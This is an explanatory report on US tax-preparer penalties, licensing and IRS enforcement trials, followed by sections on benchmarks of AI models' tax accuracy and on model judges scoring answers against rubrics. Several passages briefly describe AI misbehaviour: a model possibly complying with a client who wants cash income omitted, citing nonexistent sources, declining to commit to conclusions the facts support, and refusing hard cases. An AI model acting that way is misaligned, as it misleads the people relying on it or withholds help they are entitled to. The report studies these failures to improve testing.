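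McLaughlin (2023), in *Rethinking Tax Return Preparer Penalties*, argues for larger fines. A $1,000 penalty hurts a preparer with a few low-paying clients, but a busy preparer can cover it with fees from other clients. The penalty applies only to the return on which the IRS found the problem, although a preparer who breaks the rules on one return has usually done so on others. McLaughlin supports raising the minimums to $5,000 and $10,000. He also suggests charging $1,000 for every return the preparer completed that year, either instead of the higher minimums or in addition to them.

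This would get a busy preparer's attention. But the average preparer has about 98 clients, so a single unreasonable position could cost $98,000, far more than many could pay. Examiners might also hesitate to impose such a large penalty. They already seem to overlook smaller ones. IRS quality reviewers found 197 audits from fiscal 2009 to 2011 in which the examiner apparently hadn't considered a preparer penalty that the file supported.

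McLaughlin's proposal on deadlines seems more promising. The IRS has three years from filing to impose the penalty for an unreasonable position, and it must first show that the client's tax was too low. A client under audit can agree to give the IRS more time, but this doesn't extend the deadline for the preparer's penalty. McLaughlin would allow six years, or as long as the client's return stays open. The IRS already has unlimited time to penalize willful or reckless conduct.

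Larger fines also don't prevent errors that preparers don't know they are making. Becker's formula assumes that a person weighs a gain against a risk, but a preparer who wrongly believes that a client can't claim child-care costs without the carer's Social Security number sees neither. TIGTA explains that the IRS waives the $1,000 penalty if the preparer can show good faith and a reasonable cause for the mistake. The waiver is fair to honest preparers, but with it the penalty gives them little reason to look up rules they already feel sure of.

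A fine can still encourage care if it applies to the preparer's method and not to the result. Preparers who claim the EITC or certain other benefits for a client must ask specific questions and fill in a checklist, and they risk a penalty of more than $500 each time they don't. The penalty applies even if the client was entitled to the credit. McLaughlin objects to this, and adds that careful preparers may respond by turning eligible clients away. The IRS has estimated that the checklist takes 18 minutes to learn about and an hour and 49 minutes to prepare, which is a lot of work for a return that may bring in less than $200.

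Tax Notes' *TIGTA Criticizes IRS Efforts at Curbing Preparer Misconduct* (2018) argues that more penalties won't solve the problem of bad preparers, because collecting from them will never be easy. It argues for stopping them from preparing returns instead. The IRS can already ask the Justice Department to seek an injunction, a court order barring someone from preparing returns, which doesn't depend on the preparer's ability to pay. But litigation takes a long time, and courts barred only 70 preparers in 2016.

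### The IRS's trial of visits and letters

In 2012 the IRS began testing cheaper ways to influence preparers. Masken, who worked in the agency's Return Preparer Office, reports two years of results. The IRS selected preparers if its statistical model flagged more than half of the returns they prepared for sole proprietors. It excluded those whom other offices were already pursuing and, in the second year, those who had taken part in the first. This left 9,600 preparers in the first year and 6,800 in the second. The preparers in the trial completed an average of 250 to 280 returns a year, including 70 to 80 for sole proprietors.

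The IRS assigned preparers at random either to a treatment or to a control group that it left alone. It tried three treatments before the 2013 filing season:

- an IRS agent visited the preparer to discuss problems on returns the preparer had completed;
- a letter told the preparer that many of those returns had traits typical of errors, explained the duty to question clients properly, and warned of audits and of the $1,000 and $5,000 penalties;
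- a similar letter also recommended at least four hours of training on business income and expenses.

Each treatment and control group was to have about 1,250 preparers, enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. The visit groups were somewhat smaller in the first year because the IRS dropped preparers in four states when Hurricane Sandy struck during the visits.

The IRS counted a preparer as a success if the share of their sole-proprietor returns that the model flagged fell by at least five percentage points the next season. It chose this definition in advance so that nobody could change it to suit the results. The IRS needed a control group because preparers chosen for an unusually bad year tend to look better the next year whatever it does. The table shows how far each treatment's success rate exceeded that of its control group.

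| Treatment | First year | Second year | Cost per preparer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 12 points | 13 points | Over $100 |
| Letter with warning | 7 points | 9 points (credentialed preparers only) | Under $1 |
| Letter recommending training | 8 points | Not sent | Under $1 |

Visits worked significantly better than letters. The two kinds of letter were about equally effective in the first year, so the suggestion of training added little. The warning letter had less effect on non-credentialed preparers, raising their success rate by only five points. That probably explains why the letter appeared to do better in the second year, when the IRS sent it only to credentialed preparers.

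Masken concluded that visits weren't cost-effective, and the IRS stopped making them. Letters are much better value, costing at most about $14 for each additional preparer who improves, compared with more than $800 for visits. But visits might still pay for themselves if each one doesn't cost much more than $100 and the model is usually right about which returns are wrong. Visiting 100 preparers instead of writing to them costs at least $10,000 more and yields about five more successes, or at least about $2,000 for each one. The share of returns flagged fell by 18 percentage points for the average successful preparer, which is about 14 clients out of 80. The extra cost is therefore at least about $140 per client, compared with the $354 in additional tax that GAO found on the median wrong return from a paid preparer.

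The second condition is the trial's main weakness. The IRS checked only whether the model still flagged the returns, and didn't audit them to see whether they had become more accurate. The model had predicted errors fairly well in earlier returns, but it may have become less reliable once preparers had a reason to change their returns. For example, if it flagged businesses with high expenses relative to their income, a nervous preparer could reduce the flags by claiming lower expenses for every client, including those entitled to claim more. That would count as a success, even though some correct returns would have become wrong. The IRS didn't say in the letters which traits it had noticed, so deliberately gaming the model would have been difficult. The visits may have made it easier, because they covered specific problems on the preparer's own returns.

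Masken's estimate of the total benefit also looks too high. She credits the treatments with moving about 18,300 taxpayers toward compliance in the first year and 14,400 in the second. These figures are almost exactly 18% of all sole proprietors' returns that successful preparers handled, so they seem to include clients of preparers who would have improved anyway. Counting only the successes beyond those in the control groups and using the average caseloads gives roughly 5,000 taxpayers in the first year and 3,500 in the second.

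Other results are more reassuring. Preparers were no more likely to leave the business after a visit or a letter. Among successful preparers' clients whose returns the model flagged in both years, 22% switched preparers or prepared their own return when their preparer had received a visit, compared with 26% in the control group. The letters made no clear difference to how many clients left either. If these clients had been pushing for aggressive returns, more of them should have left.

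In the second year, the IRS also sent 8,500 preparers letters about the Additional Child Tax Credit, a refundable credit for families. These letters explained a recent change in the paperwork and didn't accuse anyone of errors. Preparers who received them made about 4% fewer claims than the control groups. Masken takes this as a sign of better compliance, but the IRS counted all claims, not just wrong ones, so part of the drop may be in claims for families who were entitled to the credit.

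It isn't clear why the letters about business income worked. They told preparers that someone was watching, which may have made a penalty seem more likely, but also reminded them of rules that some had presumably forgotten. Testing a letter with the reminder but no mention of audits or penalties would help separate the two explanations. The IRS had begun testing a purely educational letter about business income when Masken wrote.

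### Whether the improvement lasted

Masken also reports that the improvement appeared to last into the following year. Among preparers who had succeeded in the first year, 76% of the visit group still counted as successes in the second, compared with 68% and 71% of the two letter groups and 70% of the control group. None of the differences from the control group was statistically significant.

The comparison can't establish that, because it includes only preparers who had already improved and so no longer compares the groups that the IRS formed at random. Control preparers who improved without prompting may be quite different from preparers who improved after a visit. The comparison does suggest that prompted improvements lasted about as well as spontaneous ones, with roughly three in ten of each gone a year later.

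It also leaves out everyone who failed to improve in the first year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 37 of 100 visited preparers and 25 of 100 controls improve in the first year, and that 70% of those who improve in each group keep it up. That leaves about 26 visited preparers and 18 controls. If the visits only sped up improvements that would soon have happened anyway, more controls than visited preparers will improve for the first time in the second year. If 15 controls and six visited preparers do, the totals are 33 controls and 32 visited preparers. The benefit of the visits has then disappeared, but Masken's figures would be the same as if it had lasted.

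A fair test would compare everyone who received a visit or letter with everyone in the control group two years later, whether or not they had improved at first. The IRS had the data to do this, since its model scores returns every year.

### How audits change later tax returns

Economists have better evidence on whether enforcement changes taxpayers' behavior. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, where there was almost no evasion.

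*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) uses random IRS audits to estimate that the additional tax people paid in the years after an audit came to at least three times what the audits themselves had raised. An agency that judges audits only by the tax they recover directly will therefore conduct too few of them.

Audits can also backfire. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (2019), by Beer and colleagues, studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans, most of whom the IRS had not chosen at random. Taxpayers billed after an audit reported an estimated 64% more taxable income the next year than they otherwise would have. Those not billed reported about 15% less. Some of this second group may have been honest people who realized they had been too cautious. Others had probably hidden income that the auditor missed,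 and concluded that they could hide more. Audits with a low detection rate could therefore encourage some taxpayers to evade more tax.

These studies followed taxpayers, who always learn the result of their own audit. A preparer may never hear about a client's audit, so the effect on preparers is probably weaker. But some evidence suggests that the effects of enforcement spread through preparers. *Heard It through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which IRS officers visited businesses that seemed to be falling behind on payroll taxes. The businesses paid substantially more, and other clients of the same preparers paid slightly more too. Letters had a much smaller effect on the businesses that received them and none on the preparers' other clients. This is a reason to be cautious about the IRS's decision to stop visiting preparers, because its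 trial of those visits did not look for benefits beyond the preparers visited.

### Why the IRS can't require a license

The IRS tried to regulate all preparers in 2011, when it issued rules that required those without credentials to pass an exam and take 15 hours of training a year. Three preparers sued in *Loving v. IRS*. The IRS relied on a law that lets the Treasury regulate people who represent others before it, and argued that preparing a tax return was a form of representation. A district court disagreed in January 2013 and blocked the rules, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2014.

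The district court also noted that Congress had already enacted at least ten penalties for preparers' misconduct, which the new rules would partly displace. This is a reasonable reading of what Congress intended, but the ruling left the country relying on penalties that the IRS rarely imposes and mostly fails to collect. The IRS can still make preparers register for an identification number, but it cannot revoke the number for bad work. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The TAS Act Strikes a Reasonable Balance on Return Preparer Oversight* (2025) says this surprises many people.

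Because the courts stopped the program so early, nobody knows whether a national exam would have reduced errors. The remaining evidence comes from comparing preparers with and without credentials, and from the few states that have their own rules for preparers.

Credentialed preparers seem to make fewer mistakes with refundable credits. GAO's 2026 review cites its own analysis of random audits for tax years 2009 to 2011. Non-credentialed preparers had higher error rates on these credits than other preparers, IRS-trained volunteers or people who did their own returns. The random audits are stronger evidence than the IRS's targeted audits, but the groups still had different clients, and people who choose to earn a credential may already have been more careful.

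The targeted audits make the gap look larger than it is, because the IRS audits non-credentialed preparers' clients more heavily. Figures from the Taxpayer Advocate Service imply that, for tax year 2021, the IRS audited 0.51% of EITC returns from non-credentialed preparers and 0.18% of those from credentialed preparers. Audits of non-credentialed preparers' clients also produced about 38% more in adjustments per audit, so most of the difference in adjustments comes from the number of audits rather than the amount found in each.

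### Oregon and California

TIGTA reported in 2018 that four states regulated preparers: California, Maryland, New York and Oregon. In 2008, GAO compared Oregon and California with the rest of the country, using random IRS audits of returns for tax year 2001. Oregon required preparers to take 80 hours of classes and pass an exam, while California required 60 hours of classes and no exam.

After adjusting for differences between the returns, GAO found that the odds of a paid preparer's return being accurate were 72% higher in Oregon than in the rest of the country, and 22% lower in California. Odds are the number of accurate returns divided by the number of inaccurate ones, so the share of accurate returns differed by less than these percentages. For example, if 60% of returns elsewhere were wrong, about 47% would be wrong in Oregon and 66% in California.

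An obvious interpretation is that exams reduce preparers' errors but classes alone don't. An exam could keep out people who don't know the rules. It could also give the rest feedback they rarely get on the job, by making them look up rules they had wrong.

California's result gives reason to doubt this comparison, though. Sixty hours of classes are unlikely to make preparers less accurate than those in states with no requirements, even if the classes are useless. Some other difference in California's taxpayers, preparers or economy probably lowered its accuracy, and a similar difference could account for some of Oregon's advantage. GAO could adjust for what appeared on the tax returns, but not for how honest or organized the clients were. The comparison suggests an exam is worth trying, but with only two states and one tax year, it gives no reliable estimate of how many errors an exam would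 prevent.

A state could run a better test by introducing an exam in stages. It could require the exam in some randomly chosen counties a year or two before the others, then send undercover clients with the same scripted cases to preparers in both groups of counties.

### Objections to licensing and the 2026 bill

Some preparers, especially those with small businesses, oppose mandatory exams and training. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's summary of their objections, some people who have prepared accurate returns for years are bad at taking tests, and preparers lose income while they are in class. Small firms might close, leaving low-income clients with fewer affordable choices. Opponents also say that the existing penalties and identification numbers are enough.

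The last objection is hard to reconcile with the enforcement record. The objection about tests is partly right, since a written exam can't show whether a preparer will ask a client about cash income. But preparers who have worked for years without learning of their mistakes can't be sure their returns are accurate either. The effect on prices is the most serious concern, and the evidence from Oregon and California doesn't settle it. If licensing raised fees enough, some clients would prepare their own returns or turn to a ghost preparer, who doesn't sign the return and would be hard for the IRS to find.

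Other parts of the profession support regulation. The main body for certified public accountants has endorsed the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, a broad tax administration bill that includes standards for preparers. *Tax pros push for passage of Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the National Association of Tax Professionals also urged senators to take up the bill. Accountants already meet stricter requirements, so they would lose little from rules that mainly burden their cheaper competitors.

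The bill is a compromise. The January 2025 draft, as described by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, would require preparers to take training every year, avoid a pattern of errors and deal honestly with clients. Those who didn't could lose their identification numbers and pay $1,000 per violation. The draft did not require an exam. The committee's July 2026 version kept the training requirement (Cohn, 2026, *Senate committee drafts wide-ranging tax administration bill*). In that respect the bill is closer to California's system than to Oregon's.

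The power to take away an identification number may matter more than the training. Unlike a fine, it deters a preparer who has no money, because it threatens all the preparer's future fees. If an average preparer earns $180 from each of 98 clients a year, losing three years of work would cost about $53,000. Leddy reports that the bill as introduced would also make the IRS publish its final decisions to suspend or revoke a number, so clients could see which preparers to avoid.

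The IRS would still have to find the pattern of errors. Audits of 30 clients can expose a terrible preparer, but the IRS approved only 107 such investigations from its fiscal 2016 referrals, and it has fewer staff now. It could use its statistical model to choose whom to investigate, but it would be unfair to end someone's career because a model had flagged the returns. A preparer who lost the right to sign returns could also keep working as a ghost preparer. To discourage this, the 2025 draft proposed a fine of $250 per violation and up to two years in prison for intentional misuse of an identification number. The IRS was collecting only 8% of its penalties on ghost preparers in fiscal 2016, so the threat of prison would probably have to provide most of the deterrence.

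The National Taxpayer Advocate first proposed minimum standards in 2002. The Senate Finance Committee then approved two bills containing such standards, and the full Senate passed one, but neither became law. The committee approved the current bill 26 to 1 on July 30, 2026, and the Senate passed it without objection on September 30. *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House* (Erb, 2026) reports that the House had already left Washington and wasn't due to vote again until November 9. *Imagine a New Taxpayer Experience* (Jennings, 2026), published on December 4, still describes Congress as working toward the reform. If the House doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

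## How accurate AI models are on tax questions

The best AI models can compute tax returns accurately if they have all the facts and can write a program to do the calculations. They are less reliable at researching the law and gathering facts. In tests from late 2026, the leading model gave fully correct answers to 55% of research questions, mostly about corporate tax. In another test, the leading model completed 64% of individual returns perfectly when it had to ask a simulated client for some of the facts. Nobody seems to have given models and human preparers the same cases under the same conditions, so it isn't clear which make more mistakes.

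A tax preparer has to find out the facts (such as whether the piano tuner's relatives sleep in her office), research the law (such as whether a corner of a room can qualify for the home office deduction), and compute the return. Most tests of AI measure only one or two of these tasks, and a model that does well at one may do badly at another.

### Computing a return from complete facts

In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test that covers only computation. They gave models all the facts for invented 2025 tax returns and counted a return as correct only if every figure they checked matched the answer key.

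| Model | Answering directly | With web search | Writing and debugging a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

For the last column, each model read the IRS forms and instructions and wrote a program to compute every line of the return, instead of filling in the returns itself. The model corrected the program after seeing its results on a set of worked examples. The researchers then ran the finished program on returns not used in the corrections.

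Judging by the percentages, the first two columns seem to cover 50 returns and the last only 40. The ten missing returns can't explain the whole improvement, because even if GPT-6 with web search had failed on all of them, it would have got only 83% of the other 40 right.

A program that gets all 40 test returns right could still fail on about 7% of similar returns, by the rule of three. Han and colleagues also took 50 lines at random from a program that Opus 5.5 had written and compared them with a reference program. They proved that 43 always gave the same result. Six of the other seven differed because of mistakes by Opus 5.5, and the last because of a mistake in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. The test returns can easily miss such errors because they exercised only about 73% of the branches in the programs.

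Commercial tax software computes returns reliably, so this result matters more to people building the software than to people filing returns. The IRS spent $16 million and more than two years on Direct File, its own free filing program.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 51 tax returns. In the first results, published in July 2025, the best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 32% of the returns fully right. One common mistake was to calculate the tax from the brackets when the IRS requires a lookup table. In one case, this produced a tax of $2,789 instead of $2,792.

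Models that answer directly seem to have improved only from 32% to about 40% since then, but the two tests cover different tax years. The earlier models were probably trained on the 2024 rules, while the newer ones may not have been trained on all the 2025 rules, which Congress changed partway through the year. That would help explain why web search made such a difference to GPT-6.

Models get a much higher share of individual figures right than of whole returns. Answering directly, GPT-6 got 83% of the figures right but only 38% of the returns. If its mistakes had been spread independently, a return with 20 figures would have been fully right only about 3% of the time (0.832²⁰ ≈ 0.025). The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in some of the returns, partly because one wrong figure makes every figure that depends on it wrong.

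Accuracy also fell at each stage of the calculation when models had to take the facts from wage statements and other documents. In *Realm*, an April 2026 test by the data company micro1, three older models passed about 50% of the checks on copying figures, 40% of those on intermediate totals, and 23% of those on final amounts such as the refund.

### Asking for the missing facts

*TaxLab*, from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, tests something closer to the whole job of preparing a return. It consists of 55 invented individual returns for tax year 2025. An accountant designed ten starting cases, and a language model generated facts to cover a wider range of rules. DAPLab then computed the correct returns using 3,142 rules, each of which an accountant had checked against its official source. An accountant also reviewed all 55 cases and returns.

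Each model receives some of the facts, a collection of IRS guidance and a blank return, and has 30 minutes to complete it. It can get the remaining facts only by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what is asked. A model that doesn't realize a fact is missing will omit it or invent it.

DAPLab tested nine models on tax returns. Fable 5.1 got the final result right on 81.8% of the returns and filled in 91.9% of the key fields correctly. Opus 5.5 did best on the strictest measure, getting every key field right on 64.0% of returns. The final result can be right even when a field is wrong, because a mistake in an itemized deduction, for example, doesn't affect someone who is better off with the standard deduction.

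The stronger models' errors clustered in a few topics. Opus 5.5 made mistakes on the deduction for medical and dental expenses 5.2 times as often as it did on average. Weaker models' errors were spread across more of the return.

Access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points. That is four of the 55 returns, so some of the gain could be luck. Official documents can also mislead a model. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (2026) quotes a former Treasury official who worries that a model might take the heading of an IRS form, "No tax on overtime," literally, although some overtime pay is still taxable. The IRS website also keeps pages about rules that have since changed.

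It isn't clear how many of the models' errors came from failing to ask for more information. DAPLab's *TaxBench* (2026), the July plan for the same project, proposed separating mistakes caused by missing information from those caused by choosing the wrong rule or miscalculating. The results released so far sort the errors by tax topic instead.

The personal finance site NerdWallet tested consumer chatbots on the same skill, with people playing the clients. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock describes how three testers each asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity seven questions. Three of the questions came from an IRS practice quiz for enrolled agents, and the chatbots got nearly all of those right.

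The other four questions were open-ended, and the testers held back most of the facts unless a chatbot asked. One tester played a 19-year-old student who lived in Massachusetts, had a summer job in New York, traded cryptocurrency and won $700 betting on sports. The opening question mentioned none of this. The chatbots sometimes told testers to file in the wrong state or assumed they were filing as single. They also made mistakes about the law, such as misstating the standard deduction by nearly $3,000. A chatbot can do well on a licensing quiz and still handle a client badly, as critics of written exams for preparers would expect.

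The New York Times tested Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in March 2026 on eight fictional filers from a tax company's training materials. The chatbots missed the correct refund or tax due by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise*, The Star's reprint of the article. The most advanced versions did better when the reporters sorted the information by IRS form and uploaded the forms. Most filers can't do that, because they don't know which forms they need. The results are already dated, since all four companies have released stronger models since March.

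### Researching a point of law

*Tax Agent Bench* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests models on 193 private research questions. About 60% concern federal corporate income tax, and the rest cover topics such as partnerships and state taxes. Each question includes the facts, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can get them from a client. The model has up to three hours to search the web, look up laws and use a calculator before it submits one written answer.

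Another model, GPT-5.4, grades the answer against a rubric written by tax experts. The average rubric has about 24 checks, each worth one to three points. Around 40% of the checks are essential, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of available points it earns, less a deduction of up to 30% if it cites sources that don't exist.

In the first results, released in September 2026, Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 77.64%, but it passed every check on only 49.22% of the questions. An answer that failed any essential check scored zero, and no answer could score more than 100%, so Fable 5.1 must have passed all the essential checks on at least 77.64% of the questions. On at least 28% of the questions, therefore, it passed all the essential checks but failed at least one less important check.

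Vals AI has since switched to reporting the stricter measure. Its latest scores include several models released in October and November 2026:

| Model | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 54.89% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 52.30% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 51.78% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 50.75% |
| Qwen 4 Max (Alibaba) | 40.35% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 32.09% |
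| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 24.87% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | 15.17% |

With 193 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about seven percentage points, so the order of the top four means little. Vals AI's report on OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give a tax score.

Newer models aren't always better at tax. Fable 5.2 ranked first on Vals AI's overall index in mid-November, yet it did much worse on tax than Fable 5.1. Vals AI ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort but ran most of its Fable 5.1 tests at maximum effort, which may explain part of the drop. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored below its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Terra often did not commit to a conclusion that the facts supported, and the rubric gives no credit for such caution.

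Vals AI's *TaxEval* (2026) is a simpler test, with more than 1,200 tax questions that don't require research tools. Vals AI retired it because scores had leveled off. The best score was 80.38%. Fable 5.1 scored 75.96%, barely above the 74.53% of a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### How an answer can earn most of the points and still be wrong

Suppose the piano tuner asks a chatbot how much she can deduct for her workspace. The spare bedroom is 150 square feet, but she uses only a 30-square-foot corner exclusively for work. At $5 per square foot, she can deduct $150. The chatbot explains the rules well but multiplies $5 by the size of the whole room.

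| Check | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the area must be used only for business | 3 | 3 |
| Explains that the business use must be regular | 2 | 2 |
| Explains that part of a room can qualify | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the rate of $5 per square foot | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies where the deduction goes on the return | 1 | 1 |
| Calculates a deduction of $150 | 1 | 0 |

The answer earns 10 of 11 points, or 91%. But the tuner claims $750, which is $600 too much, and underpays her tax by about $150. If the experts had marked the last check as essential, the answer would have scored zero. The score therefore depends on whether the experts predicted which mistakes would hurt a client.

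Fable 5.1 also scored 91% on one of Vals AI's public questions, about a tax credit for business partners in New York and California. Its answer left out the New York statute and a category of owners who can't claim the credit in California. The missing statute would hardly matter to a client, but the missing category could be expensive for someone in it. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on the question, eleven of them because they failed the same essential check.

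The share of fully correct answers has the opposite problem, because a missing citation counts against an answer as much as a wrong conclusion does. It also favors long answers. The experts' answers average 601 words, while Fable 5.1's average 2,366. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers of any model in the September results and had the lowest share fully correct, at 20.7%. Vals AI thinks the model more often left required points out than got them wrong. Neither measure directly captures the share of answers that would leave a client no worse off, which probably lies between the two.

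### Why the figures don't show whether models beat preparers

The available tests don't settle whether AI models are more accurate than paid preparers. Fable 5.1 got the final result wrong on 18% of TaxLab returns, while most paid preparers in the undercover tests got the refund wrong. But the Times' chatbots made larger errors on average. They missed the right amount by more than $2,000, while preparers missed it by about $1,070, counting correct returns as zero, in the three undercover tests by GAO and TIGTA for which dollar figures are available. Inflation accounts for some of that difference, since the undercover tests took place between 2006 and 2014.

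Neither comparison is fair. The undercover scripts gave preparers easy ways to increase the refund, whereas TaxLab's simulated taxpayer has no reason to care about its size. None of these AI tests measured whether a model would leave out side income to please a client. The mix of easy and hard cases also differs from test to test.

On the other hand, preparers had commercial software to do the arithmetic, while the Times' chatbots had to do much of it themselves. The TaxLab figure is also for the best of nine models, whereas the investigators visited preparers without knowing which ones were good. Random audits aren't a better comparison, since the errors they find include clients' mistakes.

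For legal research, Vals AI's experts wrote the questions and reference answers, but it hasn't published a human score from other tax professionals answering the same questions. Even a very good professional might not pass every check. Someone with a 97% chance of passing each of 24 independent checks would pass them all 48% of the time, about as often as the best models do.

### How many filers use AI, and whether they notice its errors

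About 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% the year before, according to an Adobe poll that CBS News reported during the 2026 filing season. If that held for all filers, AI would be used on roughly 40 million returns, about half as many as paid preparers complete. But "using AI" could range from looking up a term to having a chatbot calculate the whole return.

Many of these people probably don't use the models with the best scores. NerdWallet chose each chatbot's default version because that is what a typical user sees. In a separate test by Vals AI on household finances, the default models in ChatGPT and Google's free products ranked 25th to 28th out of 28.

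No published study seems to have measured how often users notice wrong tax answers, but there is reason to doubt that they usually do. CBS News mentions a user of the social network X who credited an AI tool with increasing a tax refund by $1,400. The larger refund may have been correct, but the user would have been just as pleased with an overstated one.

Tax software may catch some errors before filing. Woock thinks NerdWallet's fictional filers would mostly have been fine because the software has its own questions for them to answer. Bad planning advice is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed for years, and by then the client may be unable to undo the decision.

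Some users check an answer by asking another chatbot. Rivet's *TaxBench*, an accounting firm's test unrelated to Columbia's project, describes a client who was about to sell shares exempt from federal capital gains tax. Three chatbots told the client that New York would tax the gain. The client was pricing moving trucks to leave the state when the firm explained that New York follows the federal exemption. This is one anecdote from a company that sells tax advice, but it shows how agreement among chatbots can make a wrong answer more convincing.

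Rivet's statistics don't account for this kind of shared error. Rivet reports that the best models answered 84.2% of its tax knowledge questions correctly on the first try, but would get only 42.3% right five times in a row. The second figure is 0.842⁵, which assumes that every question is equally hard and every attempt is independent. A model probably gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time. It would then be more consistent than Rivet estimates, but asking it the same question again would expose fewer of its mistakes.

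*IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that incorrect answers from the IRS's automated chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general found that the IRS collects unreliable data on how the chatbots perform. The agency therefore can't easily tell whether they work.

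### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would give the same undercover scenarios to people and models. Researchers could write new cases similar to GAO's waitress and mechanic, and have tax specialists work out the correct refunds in advance. The cases would need to be new because GAO has published its scripts and answers, which may be in the models' training data.

Trained testers would then take each case to randomly chosen preparers and to the AI products that filers use, including the free versions. They would follow NerdWallet's method of revealing a fact only when asked, unless the script told them to volunteer it. Testers should communicate with preparers and models in the same way, perhaps by text chat and uploaded documents, and both should have access to tax software.

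Having another model play the client would be cheaper than using a person, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of AI agents. Its evidence comes from retail and airline customer service, but tax clients seem at least as hard to imitate. They misremember dates, misunderstand questions and sometimes hope to avoid questions about cash income.

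Some scripts should include a client who suggests leaving out cash income, since a model that knows the law might still go along with the client. Others should include deductions that are easy to overlook, so that errors against the client can appear. The researchers should record the size and direction of each error, and whether the preparer or model asked for the facts it needed. They should count refusals separately, because a model that refused every difficult case would otherwise look more accurate than it is.

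The test would need to be larger than most of the undercover tests so far. If preparers got 80% of the returns wrong and models 60%, researchers would need about 80 returns from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 20 from each would be enough if the rates were 90% and 50%. The researchers would also need many different cases, because a model run 80 times on the same case might make the same mistake every time.

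Researchers could use the same cases to test whether users notice errors. They could show ordinary filers a mixture of right and wrong answers from preparers and chatbots, let them check the answers however they liked, and pay them for spotting the wrong ones.

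## Methods for judging AI answers that the judge cannot verify

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge an AI model's answer when the judge doesn't know the right one. The most thoroughly tested is to have a model score the answer against an expert's rubric. Good model judges apply rubrics about as reliably as another expert would, though they sometimes give high marks to answers with a fatal mistake. Debate between models helps only some judges. The remaining methods have worked mostly in experiments where the researchers knew the right answers, or where a program or a stronger model stood in for the expert.

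The piano tuner's question illustrates what each method can do. Suppose she uses the 30-square-foot corner of her bedroom every week and only for work. She can deduct $150, but a model's answer is $750, the amount for the whole room. The judge does not know the exclusive-use rule, which limits the deduction to space used only for work.

### Rubrics scored by a model

An expert can list the points a correct answer needs, and a second model can check for each one, as in Tax Agent Bench. The expert has already done the legal work, so the judge only has to recognize whether the answer contains each point. This matters because model judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the judges could have answered themselves, according to Nagl's review of legal grading (*SoK*, 2026).

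If the rubric for the tuner's case includes "calculates a deduction of $150," almost any judge will notice that an answer of $750 doesn't match. But an expert had to work out the case to write that item, so rubrics are better suited to questions that developers use many times, for testing or training, than to a client's one-off question.

In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Vals AI checked how well model judges apply rubrics to questions about US law. They chose GPT-5.4, the same judge as for Tax Agent Bench. Three attorneys and three candidate judges marked 341 rubric items across 45 answers, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the items. It wrongly passed some items and wrongly failed others, so its overall pass rate was close to theirs. But it passed roughly one in six of the items that the attorneys failed, which made up only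 about a third of the total.

Drozdov and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's 87.4% agreement with the attorneys' majority to an agreement rate of 83.4% among the attorneys. This comparison favors the judge over a human grader, because the 83.4% apparently measures how often two attorneys agreed with each other, and it is easier to agree with a majority than with one person. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 agreed with a single attorney on between 79% and 88% of items on average, which makes it about as reliable as a fourth attorney.

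Other results are weaker. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal tasks, the judge and the experts agreed on 79% of items. Tax law may be especially hard to grade. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked three people with a background in tax law to score how well models' exam answers covered 20 points of German tax law. All three gave the same score on only three of the 20 points. On a larger set of answers, a model judge's ranking was similar to the ranking by the graders' average scores (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means an identical order). The judge could therefore approximate the graders' average, but the average of three people who disagree may itself be wrong.

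Part of the disagreement came from partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between people and model judges rose by about 20 percentage points when each item had two possible marks instead of three. Nagl cautions that coarser marks raise agreement partly by discarding information.

High average agreement can also hide badly wrong individual decisions. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an exam committee had failed three model-written legal judgments for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points, presumably because it gave credit for everything other than the errors.

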